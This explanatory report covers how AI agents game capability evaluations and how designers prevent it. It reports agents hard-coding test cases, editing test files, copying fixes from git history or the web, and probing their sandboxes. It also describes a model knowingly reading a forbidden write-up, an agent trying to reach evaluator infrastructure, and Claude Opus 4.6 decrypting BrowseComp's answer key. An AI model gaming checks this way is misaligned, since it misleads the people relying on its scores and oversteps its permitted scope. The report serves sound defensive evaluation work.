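# Designing evaluations that AI agents cannot game

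## What an agent evaluation is and how an agent can game it

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. An agent evaluation measures what an agent can do by giving it tasks in a controlled computer environment and scoring the results automatically. Developers use these scores to compare models and consult the scores before releasing a new model. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also run their own evaluations. A benchmark is an evaluation published for others to reuse.

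An agent's score is meaningful only if the agent earned it by doing the task. Capable agents often look up the solution instead, or submit something that the scoring program accepts but no user would want. The designer has to prevent this without blocking legitimate solutions, which is hard because an agent can also use the tools it needs for the task to bypass it.

### The parts of an evaluation

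Take an invented task. A small Python library has a function that splits a restaurant bill, counted in cents:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder. Split 100 cents among three people and each owes 33, so one cent vanishes.

The agent receives the *task text*, a bug report: splitting 100 cents among three people should give 34, 33 and 33, and the shares should always add up to the total. The *environment* is an isolated virtual computer that holds the library's code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The agent's *tools* are a command line, a file editor and an internet connection for installing packages. The *harness* is the software around the model. It passes on the task text, carries out the model's commands and collects the changed code at the end. Then the *grader*,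 a separate program, runs two tests that the agent has not seen. One checks the 100-cent case, and the other checks that 90 cents split among three people still gives 30 each. The *score* is 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise. The headline figure is the average score across many such tasks.

An honest fix hands out the leftover cents one at a time:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
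    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

Real coding evaluations look much like this. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, builds its tasks from resolved bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and other tests that should pass both before and after the fix.

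Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines several more terms. The transcript is the full record of one run, including the agent's actions, tool outputs and any visible reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may report that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic also distinguishes the harness that runs the evaluation from the harness that lets the model act, but this report uses "harness" for both. The score measures the model and its harness together, because the model cannot open a file without a harness.

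### Two kinds of gaming, and a neighbour

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US government. In late 2025 it searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman sorted the cases it found into two categories, both of which are easy to produce on the bill-splitting task.

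The first is *solution contamination*, in which the agent reaches information during the run that gives away the solution. Suppose the library's maintainers fixed `split_bill` two years ago. The agent installs the latest release, opens the file and copies the two corrected lines. Both tests pass and the code is correct, but the designer wanted to know whether the agent can repair a bug. As CAISI notes, a programmer facing a new bug has no finished repair to copy. The solution can also leak from local files, such as a version history left in the project folder or a stray configuration file that contains the fix. An *answer key* is anything that gives away the solution in this way, such as a reference fix, a secret string or a published write-up.

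*Grader gaming* needs no answer key. The bug report mentions one case, so the agent guesses that the tests will check that case and adds two lines at the top of the function:

```python
    if total == 100 and people == 3:
        return [34, 33, 33]
```

The code passes both tests again, but when seven people split 100 cents, two cents are still lost. The designer wanted a working function, but the grader rewards any code that passes two tests, and the agent has found code that passes without working. This is a *task-design gap*, a difference between what the designer meant to measure and what the task, rules, environment and grader actually allow or reward.

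The two kinds need different repairs. A stricter grader would still accept the copied fix, because it is correct, and cutting the internet connection would not prevent the two added lines.

Both differ from *training contamination*, in which the answers were in the model's training data. On the bill-splitting task, the model would type the maintainers' fix from memory without opening any extra files. OpenAI compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. To look for contamination, OpenAI had one model question three others about SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked by hand. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem statement word for word for at least some tasks.

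Fresh tasks protect against training contamination, since a model cannot have trained on tasks that did not yet exist. But CAISI notes that an agent can still look up a task's solution, which is called solution contamination, even when the benchmark appeared after the model's release. A lookup leaves a command in the transcript, while a remembered answer may leave no evidence. "Gaming" therefore refers here only to what an agent does during the run.

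### What tools change

A model that answers a single question has only the prompt and what it retained from training. It cannot open a web page or folder that contains the answer key. It may be able to word its answer to raise its score, but it cannot read the grader's code.

An agent with a command line can list the files around it, read a project's history, download packages and run its own code against any test it finds. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI work singles out code execution because it is so flexible that it gives agents many unplanned ways to complete a task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for measuring such exploits, describes how an agent can find them without looking for them, when it comes across a metadata file or a benchmark script while exploring its folder during ordinary work and makes use of it.

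Web search has a similar effect on plain question-answering. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran web-searching agents on six medical benchmarks and recorded when the searches turned up the benchmark itself. Their main test agent could find answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older exam set, which many websites have copied. When it opened a page containing both a question from that set and its answer, it answered correctly 97.5% of the time.

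It is less clear how much this raises overall scores. On 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general benchmark, the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions where its searches had brought up no benchmark-related pages. That gap is consistent with the inflation of up to 4% that Wang and colleagues report. But the comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, so it gives only a rough estimate of the leak's effect. On another of the six benchmarks, the agent did better where no such pages had come up, scoring 92.8% against 88.0%.

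The problem is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities. A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program rewards a model for its results and the model learns to do more of whatever earned the reward. If a loosely specified task rewards an unintended solution, the model learns that solution, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST points out that developers increasingly train models this way on software tasks, so a model may have practised reward hacking before it is evaluated.

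### Two definitions of cheating

Evaluators agree on clear cases of cheating but draw the boundary in different places. CAISI says a model cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the designer meant to measure and what the designer built, so that the score no longer reflects the intended ability. Only the evaluator's intent matters under this definition. NIST specifies that a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that the solution was unwelcome.

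In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that is used to take a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI, too, uses the term without implying that the model meant to deceive.

Suppose the text of the bill-splitting task doesn't mention the internet, and the agent copies the fix from the newer release. This is plainly cheating under CAISI's definition, but under AISI's it depends on whether the lookup was out of scope, which people could dispute if the task was carelessly written.

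Now suppose the rules forbid all internet use, and the agent reads an online manual page about division before writing its own fix. The score still reflects its skill at repairing bugs, so CAISI would have little reason to object. AISI's formal definition requires a shortcut, and a manual page is hardly that. But the working test AISI used for its cybersecurity tasks was whether the model went out of scope or did something the rules prohibit, and the agent cheated by that test.

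AISI and CAISI also treat failed attempts differently. If a firewall blocks the download and the agent then fixes the bug honestly, AISI still counts the attempt. Its published figures are rates of *attempted* cheating, which it found in every model it checked. CAISI's definition, read strictly, requires that the trick solve the task, though CAISI also calls tricks that did not work "unsuccessful cheating."

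METR (2026), an independent evaluator, combines the two approaches in its report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts both exploiting bugs in the environment and using strategies the task disallows.

CAISI's definition is better for deciding whether a score is right, but it depends on the designers' intent, which they often don't write down, so two evaluators can read the same transcript and disagree. AISI's definition is easier to apply to a transcript if the rules are good. It also covers how an agent behaves when someone has told it what its limits are, which CAISI's does not.

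This report follows CAISI in using *gaming* to mean raising the score without doing the work the designer meant to measure, regardless of what the rules said or what the agent intended. It uses "cheating" and "reward hacking", which mean roughly the same thing, where its sources do. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), for instance, describes reward hacking as using shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements while violating its objective.

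### What a false score costs

Gaming most directly damages comparisons between models. If one agent copies the fix for `split_bill` and another works it out, both score 1. If the second agent's fix is slightly wrong, the agent that copied ranks first. NIST raises this as a fairness problem, because loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the instructions more closely. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that where the rules are ambiguous, the evaluation may partly measure how readily a model ignores them.

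Gaming can inflate scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested models on a set of hacking challenges and found that the average *pass rate*, the share of runs the grader accepted, was 41.5%, while the average *solve rate*, the share accepted without gaming, was 26.1%. Some models' scores were inflated as much as fivefold and others' far less, so reducing every score by the same proportion would not correct the ranking.

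Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, produced the effect on purpose. They gave three language models 135 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The models answered under different conditions: with the normal documents, with the right answer planted in one document, and with a wrong answer planted in the same place. They scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the right answer planted than with the wrong one. Part of that gap may come from wrong answers misleading the models, but it does show that the scores depended on the planted answer. With the normal documents, the larger of two related models scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller. With the right answer planted, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher, a difference too small to count as a reversal. These were small models, well behind the frontier of 2026, but it is hard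 to separate strong models from weak ones of any size with a test on which all of them can copy the answer.

False scores also send research in the wrong direction. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of flaws in agent benchmarks, benchmark scores now guide investment and deployment as well as the choice of model. OpenAI's changing advice shows how hard it is to know which scores to trust. In February 2026 it gave up on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the final figure came from broken ones. Passing a broken task is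 not always gaming, since a correct fix can also pass a badly written test, but a research team that relied on those ten points was guided partly by noise.

Gaming matters most when a score informs a safety decision. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust, but it still had to judge whether the model had reached the level of AI self-improvement that OpenAI's safety framework classes as critical. It concluded that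 the model had not, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

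## Deciding what the task measures and writing the rules

A designer can decide much of what counts as a genuine success before any agent runs. A natural order is to name the ability, list the routes to a solution that demonstrate it, then those that don't, and finally check that an agent can take one of the permitted routes.

### From an ability to a list of routes

An agent can fully satisfy the instruction "Fix `split_bill`" by copying the maintainers' fix, because the instruction specifies only a result. Writing down the ability being measured, "find and repair a fault in unfamiliar code, given a user's report", makes it easy to decide whether most approaches count. Reading the library's code, running it on other totals, and looking up how Python divides integers all count. Opening a later release or adding a special case for 100 cents and three people does not.

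The designer has to decide whether to allow a few of the routes an agent might take, such as looking at how another library splits bills. A useful test, which CAISI applied to its own benchmarks, is whether a person doing the same job would have access to the same resources. Programmers often read other libraries, so that route is fair.

A rule that bans a whole tool, such as "no web search", often blocks honest routes as well as dishonest ones, because the same tool can serve both. Cybench is a set of challenges from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or take apart a file, to recover a secret string called the flag. Many winners later publish write-ups. Kouremetis had an AI judge look for cheating on these challenges, with instructions that allowed a web search about a general attack technique but not one that combined the competition's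 name with the word "writeup". Printing the contents of the flag file was cheating if the agent did it on its own machine, but it was the intended solution if the agent injected the same command into the target server as part of an attack.

### How CAISI rewrote its CVE-Bench rules

CAISI had to revisit these decisions for CVE-Bench, a benchmark meant to measure whether an agent can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of such flaws.) The agent attacks a server running software with one of these flaws and has to use the flaw to produce a specified effect, such as creating a particular file or making the server unresponsive.

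The old prompt restricted the agent to the "information, files, and machine instances provided to you". It also warned that the agent would "fail the interview" if it looked up public exploits or further details of the vulnerability online.

Taken literally, this bans downloading the target software's source code. CAISI considered that download reasonable because human vulnerability researchers often do it. An obedient agent would therefore have worked without code that a less obedient agent read. The same prompt was also too loose, because it never required the agent to use the vulnerability in question, and some agents crashed the server by other means.

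The new prompt has two rules. The first lets the agent download and study the target's source code but forbids it from searching, online or "through any tool", for more information about the flaw, such as a published analysis or a working exploit. The second requires the agent to exploit the described CVE. If it produces the effect another way, such as with a generic denial-of-service attack, the task ends and the attempt counts as a failure. CAISI also began putting rules in clearly labelled blocks that contain no hints or suggestions.

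This is a clear improvement because the ban now covers a kind of information instead of everything outside the folder. The mention of other tools also matters, because CAISI had found agents on Cybench fetching walkthroughs from the command line. The rule is still unclear about an agent that downloads both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the software. Comparing them may show exactly where the flaw is, and reviewers could disagree about whether that counts as inspecting source code or looking up the vulnerability. Naming the permitted version in the rule would settle this.

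If the rules are too loose, an agent can score well without the ability being tested, and the evaluator has no stated reason to fail it. CAISI's Cybench prompt, for example, had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs. Rules that are too strict lead to a score that understates what the model could do in realistic conditions. That may be the worse mistake in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, because a model that could attack real systems would look harmless.

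CAISI advises that a prompt state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". It says "only" because an unenforced rule lowers the scores only of agents that obey it. If the bill-splitting task forbids internet use and nobody checks, an agent that ignores the rule can look up the finished fix, while one that obeys can't consult the Python manual. So each rule needs enforcement, either through a technical block or through a transcript review that can turn a pass into a failure. Better rules also make the review easier. When CAISI switched to its new prompts, its transcript-analysis tool raised fewer false alarms.

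The rules also belong in the benchmark's documentation, where other evaluators can find them. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified did not clearly state a preferred setting for internet access. CAISI had been running the benchmark with access, and learned that others ran it without access by reading transcripts they had posted.

### Checking that a permitted route exists

Tightening the rules can accidentally make a task impossible to solve honestly. For example, if the library in the bill-splitting task needs a package that the environment lacks, cutting the internet connection makes the task unsolvable. The solvability check therefore has to come last, in the same environment and under the same restrictions the agent will face.

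The basic check is to run a reference solution, a known working answer, through the grader. Anthropic recommends having one for every task, because it shows that the task is solvable and that the grader is set up correctly. *ContractBench* (2026) has 33 tasks, each in ten randomised versions, and required its reference solutions to pass all 330. *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark set in business software, grades its reference solutions by the same process as the agents' work, and all 300 received full marks. Its designers also ran the grader on all 300 environments without an agent, to confirm that doing nothing scores zero.

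A reference solution cannot show whether the task text contains enough information, because its author already knows what the grader checks. Suppose the bug report on `split_bill` had asked only that the shares add up to the total. An agent might reasonably return 33, 33 and 34, and fail a test that expects 34, 33 and 33. The designer's own fix would pass, so the designer wouldn't notice the missing requirement. Anthropic describes a real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests require a particular location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

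To catch this, a reviewer has to start from the task text. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) used an AI model to compare each task's instructions with its grader and check that the instructions were sufficient and did not reveal hidden answers. A human baseline is a stronger check but much more expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, had two people independently complete every task, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. As a further test for ambiguity, Anthropic proposes checking that two experts, judging separately, agree on whether an answer passes.

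Agents' results can reveal a broken task, but only late in the process. Anthropic notes that when a frontier model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard. But a pass rate above zero is weaker evidence that a task works than it seems, because the agent may have passed by gaming it.

An agent can score points on an impossible task only by circumventing it, so an honest agent scores zero however capable it is. Researchers sometimes build impossible tasks on purpose to measure how agents behave in this situation, but in a capability evaluation such tasks corrupt the score and can also provoke risky behaviour. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no agent could solve it. The model under test wrote code, ran it on an external service on the open internet, and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off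 a security alert and did no damage, though AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models on nine programming problems whose graders rejected valid answers or relied on wrong test data. The models hard-coded answers or edited the test files in 23.6% of runs, compared with close to zero on nine problems with sound graders. Gomez also links such defects to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems when given tasks that were impossible as configured.

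No designer will catch every defect in a task, so it helps to give the agent a legitimate way to respond when it finds one. Gomez added a tool for reporting faulty tasks, which on its own lowered the rate of gaming from 23.6% to 15.0%. A written policy that named the forbidden acts lowered it to 9.7%, and the policy and tool together lowered it to 5.3%. Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the defect, so the designer also gets a list of tasks to repair. The experiment covered only nine problems. The prompt also told agents that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", which may account for some of the tool's effect.

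### How far instructions help

A single sentence against reward hacking had less effect in Gomez's experiment, lowering the rate only to 16.9%. Kouremetis and three colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested instructions on a larger scale, using tasks whose answers could be found with a web search.

Twenty-two models from seven developers each tried 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. More than half of the challenges were in cryptography. Each agent had a command line, Python and web search, and could work for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

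The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge "legitimately", by exploiting the actual vulnerability, and not to read the flag from configuration files or search the internet for the solution. The severe prompt said that the evaluation was monitored, listed four kinds of prohibited action, and warned that any of them meant automatic failure, even with the correct flag.

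An AI judge then read all the transcripts, and a pattern-matching program scanned them for signs that the judge had missed. The judge reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis excluded one model's 23 runs under the standard prompt because the model had mostly quit without doing anything, which left 1,495 runs in the results.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
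|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with a gaming attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with gaming | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Passes without gaming | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Under the baseline prompt the grader accepted 210 of 506 runs, a pass rate of 41.5%. Gaming occurred in 78 of those 210, or 37.1%. That figure is a share of the passes and not of all runs, so subtracting it from 41.5% would be a mistake. The solve rate is the part of the pass rate that remains:

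solve rate = pass rate × (1 − share of passes gamed) = 0.415 × (1 − 0.371) = 0.261

The counts give the same answer, since 210 − 78 = 132, and 132 out of 506 is 26.1%. The 33.0% in the table is instead the share of runs in which the agent tried to cheat (167 of 506), including 89 that failed anyway.

The solve rate of 26.1%, which excludes 78 passes judged to be cheating, probably understates what the models could do honestly. The judge counted a search for a write-up as cheating whether or not it found anything, so some of those passes may have been the agent's own work. Discarding a pass in which the agent copied the answer corrects an inflated score, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the challenge itself. The instructions produced more honest attempts, and the average solve rate rose by about ten points under the standard prompt and eight under the severe one. Claude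 Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges under the baseline prompt, only eight of them cleanly, and 20 under the standard prompt, all cleanly.

The effect of the prompts varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest attempt rate at baseline, 65.2%, but made no attempts under the severe prompt. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% under all three prompts. Under the severe prompt, fourteen models had no gamed passes and eight still had at least one.

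In a summary on Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis writes that the prompt increased cheating in four models, but the paper attributes such rises to chance. No model attempted to cheat more often under the severe prompt than under the baseline. Qwen3 Coder Next went from no gamed passes to two, but each model tried each challenge only once per prompt, and Kouremetis estimates that luck can produce a difference of up to four challenges.

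The methods changed more clearly. At baseline, 161 of the 167 attempts involved web search and 15 involved probing the agent's own machine for flag files or evaluation software, with some runs doing both. Under the severe prompt, web searches fell to 25 while probing rose to 20. Seven models that had never probed their machine at baseline did so under the severe prompt. Kouremetis suggests that the instructions redirected some cheating instead of stopping it. The rise from 15 to 20 is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the severe prompt reduced searching but did not measurably reduce probing, although it prohibited both.

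Some agents broke the rule knowingly. Under the severe prompt, Qwen 3.6 Plus spent about 145 messages on a cryptography challenge, came across a write-up, and noted that it should not read the write-up. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened the write-up and used the solution. The auditors found seven cases under the severe prompt in which a model mentioned the rule and then cheated.

Difficulty also seems to matter. On five of the 23 challenges, every baseline pass involved gaming, and those five account for 40 of the 78 gamed passes. Agents later solved two of the five honestly several times under the severe prompt, but they solved the other three honestly only once in total across all three prompts. If a model cannot find the solution in 30 minutes, such a challenge is not very different from an impossible one.

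The study cannot show which part of the severe prompt caused its effect, because the prompt was both more specific and more threatening than the standard one. The severe prompt also went against CAISI's advice by banning "reading flag files directly", although the judge accepted the same command inside an attack on the target server. A cautious agent could have passed up a legitimate solution to avoid automatic failure. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 14 challenges under this prompt, down from 20 under the standard one. That drop is larger than Kouremetis attributes to chance, but one such drop among 22 models is weak evidence.

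### What the environment has to enforce

In other tests, the effect of instructions has ranged from large to almost none. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) recounts that stricter instructions on deliberately impossible tasks cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on simple problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger codebases. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a rule against invalid shortcuts lowered gaming by only 6.2 percentage points, to a little over half of all runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, even though the tasks already had explicit rules.

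Written rules take little effort to add, and these results are a good reason to include them. But even in the best average result in the Dreadnode study, agents still tried to cheat in about one run in twelve, and a designer cannot know in advance how a new model will respond. If an agent can solve the task honestly without a resource, removing that resource protects the score whatever the agent decides to do. For the bill-splitting task, the designer can install the necessary packages beforehand and disconnect the internet. For CVE-Bench, the designer can put the vulnerable version of the source code into the environment, so that the agent doesn't need to visit the sites where other people publish exploits.

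Some rules have no such substitute. An agent on CVE-Bench must be able to send traffic to the target server, and a connection that can carry the intended attack can usually carry a crude flood of data too. The designer therefore has to rely on the written requirement to use the described vulnerability, and on a grader or reviewer that can tell whether the agent met it.

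## Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach

The answer to a task often exists in several places. The fix for `split_bill` is in the project's version history, in every later release of the library, and perhaps in an online discussion of the bug. Before running the task, the designer has to find the copies the agent could reach and delete them or block access to them.

### Answers left in the environment

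Most programmers track their changes with git, a tool that stores each saved change, or commit, in a hidden folder inside the project. To build a task from an old bug, a designer typically downloads the whole project and rolls the visible files back to the version before the fix. But as Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains, the hidden folder still holds every commit up to the day of the download unless the designer removes them. On the bill-splitting task, an agent could list them all with one command:

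```text
$ git log --all --oneline
a41c9e7 Hand out leftover cents in split_bill
5d20b13 Add tests for tipping
```

A second command, `git show a41c9e7`, would print the corrected lines.

SWE-bench Verified had this flaw. CAISI searched its own transcripts for signs of it and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. The flaw affected the reported score of IQuest-Coder-V1 more. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) presents this family of coding models as competitive with the leading closed models, and its developers first claimed 81.4% on the benchmark. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the model had obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the fix. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a technology blog, adds that the developers had used outdated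 copies of the task environments and later published a corrected score of 76.2%.

If both figures are right, the correction is surprisingly small. A quarter of 81.4 is about 20 points, so counting the copied answers as failures would have left about 61%. The model lost only about five points when it could not copy, which suggests that it could solve most of the tasks whose answers it had copied.

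A leaky environment is worse when developers also train models in it. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in uncleaned SWE-bench environments, where a model tends to earn its reward by looking at future commits. The developers tracked this behavior in another model, Qwen3-32B, by counting commands such as `git log --all` in its training transcripts.

Removing the later commits takes some care, because git keeps pointers to them in several places. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* describes a cleanup that keeps the current branch and its earlier history, so the agent can still read that history as a programmer would. The cleanup removes all other branches, tags and links to online copies, erases git's log of past positions, and then deletes every commit that nothing points to any more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a similar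 rule of deleting only what came after the original bug report.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the harness used at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. The harness deletes the whole git folder, starts a new history with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. This leaves fewer ways to make a mistake, but the agent loses old commits that might explain why the code looks the way it does. SWE-bench's maintainers stripped only the later history, and they had to do follow-up cleanup in early 2026.

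Poolside, which develops coding models, found the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks Poolside used were vulnerable, through either git history or web searches for the reference solutions.

Other answers leak through files that the designer supplied. CAISI found that agents had taken the flag for a Cybench challenge from a task configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident. Deleting the flag from the file fixes this. A designer can catch many such mistakes beforehand by searching everything the agent can open for the flag or for distinctive lines of the reference solution, although this would miss an encoded copy.

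WebArena, which tests agents on self-hosted copies of shops and other web applications, had a related flaw. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* presents an automated auditor that exploited leaked reference answers in WebArena, an instance of a flaw the paper calls "answers shipped with the test". An agent that finds such answers can submit them without using the web applications. Only the grader needs the reference answers, so the designer can store them with the grader and load them after the agent has stopped.

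Even the task instructions can reveal too much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and classed 22 as leaking details of the tests or the solution. One instruction told the agent which block of code to change inside which function. The rewritten version describes only the error the software should produce. But it isn't always obvious when a requirement becomes a hint. Of the 45 tasks where human engineers rejected an audit's complaint, 26 involved a supposed leak of this kind.

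### Answers on the web

In its Cybench transcripts, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a published walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded walkthroughs from the command line, searched them for "HTB", the prefix of that competition's flags, and submitted the match. CAISI found no such cases among the nine other models it checked, which included Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1.

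CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, so agents could find the answer to a task in a newer version of the library they were asked to fix. On two of 498 tasks, o3 read the repaired code, either by fetching the latest version from GitHub or by installing the newest release with Python's package manager and opening the files. CAISI found no successful lookups by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini or R1-0528.

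These counts are low, but they include only confirmed successes, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed some. Jain found far more copying by a later model. At Cursor, an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, set to maximum effort, working on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the git history. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the answer.

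Jain then ran the models again with the history sealed and the network closed except for package downloads. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the drops were smaller but they changed the ranking:

| Model on SWE-bench Multilingual | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
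| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 falls from second place among these four in the open environment to last in the sealed one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from about 15 points to six, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears.

Closing the network also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, so not all of the drop comes from copying. Cursor sells a competing product, but its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, so the result doesn't seem self-serving.

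I'm less sure of Jain's broader conclusion that newer models game more.

The GPT models in the same tests generally had smaller gaps. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for the later Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Those runs used repaired tasks with cleaned histories. Jain also notes that gaming increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The rate of gaming evidently depends on the setup as well as the model.

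An agent that copies an answer might have been able to solve the task without it. During an earlier stage of the SWE-Bench Pro revision, a frontier model passed 351 tasks by copying reference solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so about a third of the copied passes depended on the copy. To measure the model's ability, an evaluator has to rerun such tasks without the leak instead of marking them all as failures.

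An evaluation of web search can't cut off the agent's network access. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that search agents could retrieve test questions together with their answers, a problem they named in the title of their paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination*. On three common benchmarks, the agents found the labelled dataset itself on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, for about 3% of questions. Accuracy on those questions dropped once the researchers blocked the site.

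Blocking one site can still leave the answers available on many others. Wang and colleagues found answers to medical exam questions on revision sites, question banks and forums. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a medical benchmark. A page can also help the agent without stating the answer, for instance if it is the article the question was based on.

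### How Claude Opus 4.6 decoded the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. In March 2026, Anthropic described what Claude Opus 4.6 had done on it. In the highest-scoring setup, one coordinating agent assigned work to subagents, which could search the web, open pages and run code.

The March update to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports 11 questions that this team of agents solved in an unintended way. Nine involved ordinary leaks, in which a search turned up a paper or post that revealed the answer. In the other two, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decoded the answer key.

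The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how this happened. The model first searched honestly for the answer, in one case using about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and covering sources in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from a test, and it considered whether the question was deliberately unanswerable. It then went through known benchmarks one by one, ruling out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent subagents to look for BrowseComp.

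BrowseComp's answers were encrypted, but the method and the key were in the benchmark's public code. The model found both and wrote its own decryption program. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file's format, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. In one of the two cases, it checked the decrypted answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

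Opus 4.6 tried the same strategy on 16 more questions and failed because it couldn't read the file or get past a login. In four cases the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable response. Anthropic did not treat any of this as an alignment failure, since nobody had told the model to limit its search. The two decoded answers still count as cheating under CAISI's definition, because they reveal little about the model's ability to find obscure facts.

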